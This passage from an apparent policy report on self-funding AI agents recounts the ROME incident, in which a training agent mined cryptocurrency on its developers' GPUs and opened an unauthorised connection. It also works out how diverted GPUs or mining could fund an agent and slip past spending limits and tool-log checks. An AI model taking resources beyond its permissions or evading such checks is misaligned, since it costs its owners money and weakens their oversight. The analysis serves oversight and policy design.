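A budget matters most to an agent that can trade profitably but has no money. In Vending-Bench, the $500 pays for the first stock, and sales can pay for everything after that. Ten times as much money would not produce ten times the final balance, because one machine at one location can sell only so much. To use more capital, the agent would need more machines, which Claudius depended on people to set up.

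Andon Market started with 200 times as much money as the simulated business and still lost money. At its average rate of loss, another $100,000 would keep it open for about a year but would not make it profitable. A budget can keep a business open while it is improved, as it did for Claudius between the two phases, but Anthropic and Andon Labs made most of those improvements. Luna spends more than it earns, so it fails the break-even condition that automatons also have to meet.

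A large sum also gives people a reason to cheat the agent. The Wall Street Journal's reporters emptied their machine to get a story, and a thief would try at least as hard to get $100,000. Many of Claudius's losses came from ordinary requests for discounts and refunds, so an agent can lose its money without anyone stealing a key or a card number. A spending limit helps when an agent makes foolish purchases, but it doesn't stop the agent from selling tungsten for less than it paid. A rule in the checkout software could block sales below cost.

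An owner can reduce the risk by handing over the money in stages. Suppose Andon Labs had given Luna $20,000 at first and promised another $20,000 after a month in which revenue exceeded the shop's running costs. If Luna never reached that target, Andon Labs would have lost at most $20,000, plus the rent still due on the lease. But some sound businesses lose money in their early months, and this rule would close them too.

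An agent that becomes good at business needs less help from its owner and less money to start with. Anthropic points out that criminals could use such agents to finance their activities, and that more capable AI systems may have reasons of their own to acquire resources without human oversight. Limiting the first deposit to $500 would then be a limited safeguard, because the agent could reinvest its profits. To keep the agent's funds at $500, the owner would also have to collect the earnings regularly.

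## ROME: an agent with compute but no payment account

Unlike the AI-run shops, which began with money and had to buy what they needed, ROME began with computing power and no money. Teams linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained ROME, a 30-billion-parameter model, to carry out software tasks by itself. During training, an agent used some of the teams' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins. Nobody had told it to do this.

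The account comes from *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on ROME. Most of the report is about training software, and it describes the incident in two paragraphs. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026), the teams published the report in December 2025 and revised it in January. News outlets did not cover the incident until March.

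### How the team noticed

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the agent's actions.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and others looked like traffic from mining software. Nothing in the training statistics had revealed the mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept coming back at irregular times and in several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own records and found that they matched particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had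 started the steps that caused the traffic.

The agent also opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team writes that the agent's tasks neither included nor required any of this. They say the mining reduced training capacity, raised costs, and created legal and reputational risk.

In response, the team reviewed all its logs and sorted the unsafe behaviour into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of limits that people had set, and conduct that people could not trust or trace. It then built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task in which changing protected system files looks like a convenient shortcut. The team paired these tasks with examples of an agent avoiding the hazard, for later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the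 model's restrictions. *Let It Flow* tests ROME on coding, tool use and general agent tasks, so the results don't show whether the new examples would prevent mining.

### What the report leaves out

The report doesn't specify the coin, the number of GPUs or how long they mined. It doesn't mention any coins earned or an address to receive them.

The payout address would be especially informative. Mining software normally needs one to receive payment. If the agent created its own wallet, it held the key and could have spent the coins. If it copied the address from an online guide, any income went to a stranger. It might also have made up an address that nobody could use. Even with its own wallet, the agent might soon have lost access to the coins, because each task has a separate sandbox and a key stored there would probably have disappeared at the end of the attempt.

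ROME may not have done the mining. It learned partly from recordings of stronger models at work, including Claude and a much larger model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The report attributes the incident to reinforcement learning, but describes it in the chapter on preparing such data, before the chapter on training. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons* pointed out this inconsistency and suggested that one of the stronger models might have been responsible.

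### Acquiring resources, or something plainer

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) links the incident to "convergent instrumental goals", intermediate aims such as getting money or compute that help with almost any final aim. The post that opened the LessWrong discussion went further and claimed the model had concluded that money would help it complete its task. *Let It Flow* reports no such reasoning by the model. It calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which could just mean by-products. Money would also have been little help with the tasks, which required passing software tests inside a sandbox. If the agent mined to acquire resources, it must have had an aim beyond the task or misjudged what the task needed.

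A weak reward could explain the mining without any such aim. In reinforcement learning, ROME received a positive reward only when an attempt passed all the tests. The rule paid nothing for mining, but it doesn't appear to have deducted anything either. The training method divides each attempt into chunks, most of which end with the use of a tool, and credits each chunk with:

G = γ^Δ × R

R is the final reward, Δ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a successful attempt earns a reward of 1. A mining step five chunks before the end receives 0.9^5, or about 0.59, even though it contributed nothing to the success. Training makes that step more likely next time. Over many attempts the effect should roughly cancel out, because attempts without mining succeed too. The mechanism therefore better explains how mining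 could persist by luck than why an agent would start mining.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also favours training as the explanation, and stresses that the agent made no conscious choice. But it describes mining as a way to get a high score, which goes beyond the evidence. The score depended on the tests, and the team says passing them didn't require mining.

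ROME could have started mining by copying patterns from its training data. Some of its training tasks came from command-line sessions that people had posted on developer forums, and it was trained on about 300 billion tokens of teacher models' recorded work. The internet also has many mining guides and stories about hidden miners on hacked servers. A model with command-line access to GPUs might continue a familiar pattern without having any use for the coins. The team filtered its training examples for quality but doesn't report whether any of them involved mining.

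The most specific explanation, and the hardest to verify, comes from a LessWrong commenter quoting an X post that they attribute to Alibaba. According to the post, a model had to investigate unusual processor use on a server and decided to simulate a miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". On this account, the miner was a prop in a security exercise. A miner would be a natural choice, since *SecRespond* (2026), a later benchmark that tests agents on investigating hacked servers, also uses hidden miners as the problem to find.

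The post doesn't match the report well. A simulated miner doesn't need to use GPUs or send mining traffic, and one made for an audit has at least some connection with the task. The model may have run real mining software as its "simulation", or the post may describe only one of several episodes.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of later incidents at other AI developers, separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. For ROME, the evidence that the agent acted is fairly good, because the matching times and the logs make an outside attacker or a wrong setting unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the team hasn't published the logs, and even the full logs might not show whether the agent was following instructions hidden in a file it had read.

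The public evidence isn't enough to tell the possible motives apart, but the team's records might be. If the agent had created a wallet, saved its key outside the sandbox and later tried to spend the coins, that would be strong evidence that it was trying to acquire resources. A wallet address from a published guide would suggest copying. If the mining occurred only in security tasks, it was probably part of the task. If it became more common as reinforcement learning went on, the reward probably contributed. If a teacher model did the mining, the reward can be ruled out, because the team wasn't training that model.

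### Money without a customer or a bank

A cryptocurrency miner uses compute to get money, the reverse of what the agents in the earlier cases did. The miner runs a program that does the calculations a blockchain requires. Most miners join a pool, which combines their work and divides the new coins among them. One pool for a coin called Pearl keeps a 1% fee, according to MiningBoard, a website that compares mining income. The pool sends the rest to an address, which anyone can create without permission.

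Mining avoids most of the controls on agents' spending, because card tokens and wallet limits restrict outgoing payments and a miner only receives money. The OpenLife agents and Andon Market failed at finding customers, but a miner doesn't need to find any, since the blockchain pays for valid work regardless of who did it.

The owner of the machines can still stop the mining, as Alibaba did, but has to notice it first. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking the recorded actions of an agent's tools against a list of permitted actions. It acknowledges that this check would miss ROME's use of GPUs unless the agent had started the mining through a recorded tool. A firewall is more likely to catch the mining, because a miner has to communicate with its pool or blockchain.

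Mined coins are less useful than dollars, because an agent would usually have to exchange them for a stablecoin before it could spend them. Bytwork's *The payback of mining* warns that some coins with high advertised returns trade so little that miners may be unable to sell them.

### What one GPU earns in a day

The table compares a day's mining income with a day's rent at Daytona's preemptible and on-demand rates. Rent includes electricity, so electricity costs are not subtracted from the mining income.

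| GPU and source | Mining income per day | Rent per day | Share of rent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, MinerCompare | $0.77 | $13.68 to $23.76 | 3% to 6% |
| RTX 4090, Bytwork | $2.96 | $13.68 to $23.76 | 12% to 22% |
| H100, MiningBoard | About $10 | $54.48 to $94.80 | 11% to 18% |

The first figure comes from MinerCompare's *GeForce RTX 4090*, which calculates income from mining a small coin called Gemlink. An owner would pay $0.48 for electricity and keep $0.29. Bytwork's figure is a yearly income of $1,080 divided by 365. After costs, the owner would keep only $32 a year.

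The H100 figure is for mining Pearl. In August 2026, MiningBoard put the profit at $6.65 to $8.57 a day, depending on the version of the chip. Adding back the cost of electricity, at MinerCompare's rate of about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, gives at most about $10 a day. Pearl launched in late April 2026, so the agent in ROME's training cannot have mined it. With the coins available at the time, the agent probably earned no more than a few dollars a day per GPU, if it earned anything.

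Someone who rents a GPU to mine therefore loses most of what they spend. *PEARL mining ROI in 2026*, from Lord of Pearls, a promotional site for miners, lists H100s for as little as $1.20 an hour. Even at that price, the rent is $28.80 a day, nearly three times the income from mining.

An agent that uses somebody else's GPUs pays no rent, so anything it mines is a gain. Trend Micro's *Navigating the Landscape of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Mining* explains that mining on ordinary processors becomes worthwhile for criminal groups when the cloud provider or its customer pays for the electricity, and that these groups take over as many machines as they can. An agent that diverted 100 H100s for a day would earn about $1,000 by mining Pearl, while renting them on demand would cost $9,480. Two H100s would earn about $20 a day, slightly more than the $18.49 that the modest agent in the Automaton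 example needs to keep running. The agent would need about 24 RTX 4090s to do the same by mining Gemlink.

Mining could also turn restricted money into unrestricted money. An agent with Stripe's default limit of $100 could rent an H100 from Daytona for 44 hours at the preemptible rate and mine about $18 worth of Pearl, if Daytona allowed mining. It would lose 82% of the allowance, but the card's limits would not apply to the coins. An agent that only wanted compute would have no reason to do this.

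Mining is usually a poor use of an AI chip. MiningBoard estimates that an owner could make $21 to $57 a day by renting out an H100 for AI work, several times the profit from mining Pearl. But an agent that has diverted somebody else's machine may not have a marketplace or customer through which to rent it out. The agent could also use the GPU to run another copy of a model, which would give it more inference without needing money.

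### How quickly the income can change

These estimates can go out of date within weeks. In May 2026, an RTX 5090 briefly earned about $33.80 a day from Pearl, but by the end of the month it earned $17.19, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (NewMaxx, 2026). In August, MiningBoard listed a profit of $2.90. Each new miner reduces everyone else's share of the coins, and the coin's price can also fall.

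Pearl suits AI hardware because it uses matrix multiplication, the same arithmetic that runs AI models (Philpot, *Pearl (PRL)*). Its developers advertise that mining can perform AI inference at the same time. If that worked, an agent could earn coins from calculations it needed anyway. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) measured the equivalent of about 320,000 GPUs mining Pearl and found that they produced no useful AI computation. The protocol accepts random calculations, so miners have no reason to do anything harder.

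Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts* reports that Together AI, which rents out AI computing, nevertheless offers discounted inference on one model, subsidised by income from Pearl mining. Basu objects that the company runs that model on its own GPUs, separately from the mining.

The mining rush also made compute harder to get. Basu found that rental prices for budget GPUs rose 38% after the release of Pearl's mining software, and the share in use rose from 57% to 94%. An agent that pays for its own servers could face higher bills because other people or agents had started mining.

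## Identity checks at banks and cloud providers

A miner can earn cryptocurrency without opening an account, but an agent that wants dollars, a payment card or a server from a large cloud company usually needs one, and the provider may have to identify the customer. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. American cloud companies have no general duty to do so, although the US Department of Commerce proposed one for their foreign customers in January 2024.

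### Why a bank account needs a legal person

A bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and only a legal person can be owed a debt. Legal persons are human beings and organisations, such as companies, that the law allows to own property and make contracts. An AI agent is neither, so if a bank opened an account in an agent's own name, nobody would have the right to demand the balance, and the bank would have nobody to sue over an overdraft. A company run entirely by an agent can have an account, but the money belongs to the company, and people have to register the company and answer for it.

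Laws against money laundering also require banks to check who their customers are. American banks must collect an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, then check enough of this to form a "reasonable belief" that they know who the customer is. For a company, they generally also identify whoever controls it and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it. EU banks must verify customers and owners too, ask what the account is for, and watch for payments that don't fit.

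Cryptocurrency exchanges have similar duties. In the United States, an exchange that moves customers' money must register with the Treasury and verify its customers' identities. In the EU, an exchange needs a licence under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) and must send the payer's and recipient's names with a transfer to another exchange.

The rules for stablecoin issuers are newer. Congress passed the GENIUS Act in 2025. It takes effect by January 2027 and puts American issuers under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. The EU's MiCA regulation allows only banks and licensed electronic-money companies to issue a coin tied to a single currency, and both already have to identify their customers.

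A stablecoin issuer's customers are the people and firms that buy coins from it or redeem them for dollars. Between purchase and redemption, the coins pass through wallets whose owners the issuer may never have identified. An AI agent that earns and spends only USDC may therefore never face an identity check, and usually needs a person only to exchange the coins for money in a bank.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

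The law firm Steptoe likens the proposed checks to those that some American financial institutions already carry out, though the proposed checks have a different purpose. The Department of Commerce proposed them in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) to address foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can trace them.

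The proposal covered American companies that rent out computing on which customers can run software of their choice, known as infrastructure as a service. It included resellers, free trials, virtual servers and whole machines, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It also excluded domain name registration because registrars supply no computing, so in Cloudflare's demonstration of an agent that buys hosting and a domain name, only the hosting could have required a check.

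A provider would have collected the following from every new and existing customer:

- name and address
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account

The provider would then have worked out which customers were foreign and verified only those, using documents or other evidence. For an organisation, it would also have verified any foreign individual who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. The Department of Commerce decided against requiring national identification numbers because it considered this unnecessary and too burdensome. Providers would have kept their verification records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and told the Department each year how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer.

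The proposal defines a customer as a person or an organisation and doesn't consider software that signs up for itself. If an agent worked for a German company, the provider could have verified the company. An American's agent would have needed no verification, however much computing it rented. If nobody stood behind the agent, the provider could not have told whether its customer was American or foreign. It would presumably have treated this as a failed check and followed the procedure it was required to have for such cases, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely. A company that sells servers without an identity check, as Conway does, would have had to introduce one if it was American.

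#### Reports on large training runs

The proposal would also have required a provider to report to the Department when a foreign customer rented computing to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws. The report would have included the customer's details. The Department planned to define "large" later, in technical conditions that it could update.

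The presidential order behind this part set an interim threshold of 10^26 calculations. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed would need about 70 million hours to reach it, at a cost of more than $270 million at Daytona's on-demand rate. The reports were therefore aimed at foreign AI developers, and would not have covered an agent renting a few GPUs to keep itself running.

### What became of the proposal

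The Department appears never to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal also lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when Executive Order 14110 was revoked. A notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, records the revocation but still lists the older Order 13984 among the steps against foreign cyberattacks.

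| Part of the proposal | Order it relied on | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying foreign customers | 13984, from 2021 | The order remains, but no final rule is known |
| Making foreign resellers verify their customers | 14110, from 2023 | The order is gone |
| Reporting large training runs | 14110, from 2023 | The order is gone |

The government could therefore still revive the customer checks without a new law, but it has concentrated instead on who gets to use advanced chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that American export controls did not generally cover a foreign company that rented a chip over the internet, because the chip stayed where it was. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Department control such access, and in July the bill was awaiting a Senate vote.

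In November the Department acted without it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. The rule still applies to the movement of chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

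"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $3,000 an hour to rent at Daytona's on-demand rate. A data centre near the threshold has to find out where its biggest customers are based, but it doesn't have to learn anything about a customer who rents one GPU. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions for some chip exports take a similar approach, covering the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and the identification of remote users in countries such as China, Iran and Russia.

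India has a broader requirement. In 2022 its computer security agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual servers to record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, along with their reason for renting the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires domain name registrars to verify some customer details but imposes no comparable duty on cloud companies.

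### Who answers for an agent's payments

The law mostly treats an AI agent that makes payments as a tool of whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted since 1999, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Its drafters had much simpler programs in mind, but the principle suits a shopping agent well enough, so someone whose agent orders shoes has bought them.

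Payment rules fit AI agents less well, because they often assume that a human is present. In the EU, someone paying online must normally prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, something they have, or a physical trait such as a fingerprint. Repeated payments are exempt, but only if they all go to the same recipient for the same amount, as with a subscription. An agent that pays different amounts to different sellers needs some other legal basis for each payment.

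Wu (2026) writes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that existing regulation can hold a company responsible when it deploys an agent. Responsibility is unresolved when the responsible party is unknown, as when an anonymous developer runs an agent on decentralised computers and the agent deals with financial services in many countries. Someone may still be responsible, but a court would not know who and may lack jurisdiction.

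Suppose an AI agent takes $500 from a customer for a report and never delivers it. The customer would first look for whoever started the agent or receives its profits. If neither can be found, the customer could turn to the companies that helped it run, such as its host or the supplier of its language model. Those companies could reasonably object that they sold an ordinary service and knew nothing about the report. Unless a court or a new law makes one of them pay, the customer loses the money.

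A stablecoin issuer may still be able to freeze the agent's coins. If the agent pays for its own inference, losing the balance both penalizes it and stops it from running. But the freeze compensates the customer only if the agent still has the $500 and the issuer can transfer it to them.

Lawmakers could make hosts liable for agents whose owners cannot be found. Hosts would then want to know their customers even if no regulation required it. They might also refuse small or unusual customers who would never have caused trouble.

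### What a person in the middle contributes

When an agent has to pay through a person, that person supplies a legal identity that a bank or cloud company can check. One company can then vouch for the person to another, as Stripe does when it vouches for a user to a hosting provider. Others also have someone to complain to, bill or sue. Because the person will receive the bill, they have a reason to set a spending limit and read the statement.

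The person can also refuse, and they know things the agent may not, such as whether the company already owns a server or is short of money this month. If the operator of the DN42 agent had needed to approve each machine, they would probably have asked why the agent needed five large servers to scan hobbyists' small ones.

The last contribution is delay, which gives a bank's fraud checks time to work and limits how often a faulty agent can repeat a mistake. People usually see delay as a drawback, and an agent that has to wait an hour for approval is useless for buying concert tickets. But if the DN42 agent had needed to wait an hour for approval of each $100, it could have spent at most $2,400 in a day instead of more than $6,500, even if the operator had approved everything without reading it.

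Requiring a person's approval gives some protection even if that person isn't wise. A tired person who approves nine requests out of ten still stops the tenth, and an inattentive one still slows the agent down. But the protection is weaker than it looks if the person reads a misleading explanation, as the buyer of the $80 camera did.

### One approval and many payments

A person who approves an AI agent's budget once, rather than approving each purchase, still supplies a legal identity and can be held responsible. But they no longer delay each purchase or have a chance to refuse it, unless software stops the agent and asks for approval again. The paperwork would look much the same either way, because the same verified customer is behind the account.

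People approve a budget in advance because reviewing many small payments is impractical. At the average x402 payment of 5.5 cents, a $100 budget covers about 1,800 payments. Approving them individually would take five hours at ten seconds each, and a person would stop reading long before the end. Advance approval therefore gives up little oversight when payments are this small. It gives up more when payments are large and few, since someone who lets an agent spend $5,000 on servers could easily have reviewed five orders of $1,000.

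Responsibility is also harder to assign when a person approves a budget instead of a particular order, because they can more plausibly deny having wanted what the agent bought. Someone who approved "cloud services up to $5,000" in March may truthfully say in September that they never imagined the agent would rent GPUs to run copies of itself. They may still owe the money, but an identity check at sign-up doesn't help to settle whether they are to blame for what the copies did.

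Identity information also goes out of date. A company can change owners or close while its agent keeps paying from an account that still has money in it. The Department of Commerce wanted any new owner above the 25% threshold to go through the same identification as the original customer. It also asked whether providers should collect a foreign customer's details again if the account had been unused for more than two years. An agent could defeat the purpose of an inactivity rule without doing anything wrong, by keeping an account active for years after its principal has lost interest.

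It would be better for software to ask the person again when the agent's behavior changes, such as when it first pays a new kind of seller, doubles its usual daily spending or tries to open another account. Most payments would go through without interruption, and the person would review only the few that changed what they had agreed to. Stripe already tells companies that use its new interface to get fresh approval before raising a spending limit. An expiry date on the agent's budget also helps, because a person who has forgotten about the agent will not renew the budget.

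### Whether to check cloud customers more strictly

Compute is a sensible place for an identity check, because an agent may avoid banks but needs hardware to run on. How much a check would add depends partly on what AI systems can do without help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023) tested four simple agents on twelve tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. By late 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models did best at simplified tests of obtaining money and compute, but were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves under real conditions.

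Verified identities would be most useful against an agent that spreads by starting copies of itself. If every account has a verified owner, a host that finds one copy can look for the others under the same name and shut them down together. Investigators could do the same across several hosts. Without verified identities, hosts and investigators have to recognise each copy by what it does.

An identity check doesn't reveal who or what is using an account after it opens. Checks also wouldn't have prevented most of the losses in the cases so far. The operator of the DN42 agent had an AWS account, and ROME's compute belonged to the teams training it. Spending limits and monitoring would have addressed both. Some commenters on an early version of the American plan thought determined attackers would get around any check. That is a reason not to rely on identity checks alone, but they can be worth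 having even if they stop only careless attackers and unattended software.

#### What the checks would cost

The Department estimated that its proposal would cost a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Department didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate is based on 25 cloud providers, and the high estimate adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers. The Department said most of these resellers probably don't resell cloud computing.

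The estimate for a single check is more informative. The Department allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time at $118 an hour, or about $39, for each new foreign account. It assumed each company would open between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year, which looks low for large cloud companies that sign up customers worldwide. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 new foreign customers would spend about $3.9 million, though it would probably automate much of the work.

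A $39 identity check costs almost twenty times as much as renting a server for one hour at $2, but adds 1.4% to the price of renting an H100 for a month at $2,844. Agents make small purchases more common, because they may buy a little from many sellers. Verifying one foreign developer separately at all 66 companies in Stripe's catalogue would cost $2,574. Having one company do the check and the others rely on it would be much cheaper, and the Department proposed to let American resellers use their supplier's programme in this way.

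The Department could not quantify the benefits. It argued, plausibly, that attacks through rented servers are expensive and becoming more frequent, but it had no estimate of how many the checks would prevent.

#### Privacy and providers abroad

The checks would have affected Americans too. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, but to tell who was foreign, they would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from everyone. The Department of Commerce said that many providers already hold this information. It proposed limits on which employees could see the records, and asked whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that turned out to be purely American. Thieves could still target the stored identity records, and people such as journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to rent a server without giving their name.

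Commenters also warned that foreign customers would leave for providers in other countries. They said this about the proposal's harsher powers, which would have let the Department bar customers from a particular country, but the worry applies to ordinary checks too. India's experience supports it to some extent. After the 2022 directions, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN, which sell private internet connections, removed their servers from India to avoid keeping records on their users. These companies sell privacy, so they had more reason to leave than an ordinary cloud provider would.

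An agent may be able to change countries more easily than a business with staff and paperwork in one place can. If so, a national rule would mainly move such agents to hosts abroad, unless the main countries with GPUs adopted similar rules. The most advanced chips are a partial exception, because the American government can attach conditions when it allows their export, as it did in November. Those conditions cover only large data centres abroad, not the cheap servers and ordinary inference that a self-funding agent would buy.

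There is therefore a good case for checking the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing, but a weak one for demanding a passport from everyone who wants a small server. A provider could start with an email address and a working payment method, which most already require, and verify the customer's identity once their total spending passes a few hundred dollars a month. It would also have to decide whether to give customers access before verifying them, a question the Department asked. A day or two of provisional access is convenient for human customers, but an agent can run up a large bill in that time. A provider that lets agents in early should therefore keep their spending limit very low until the check is complete.
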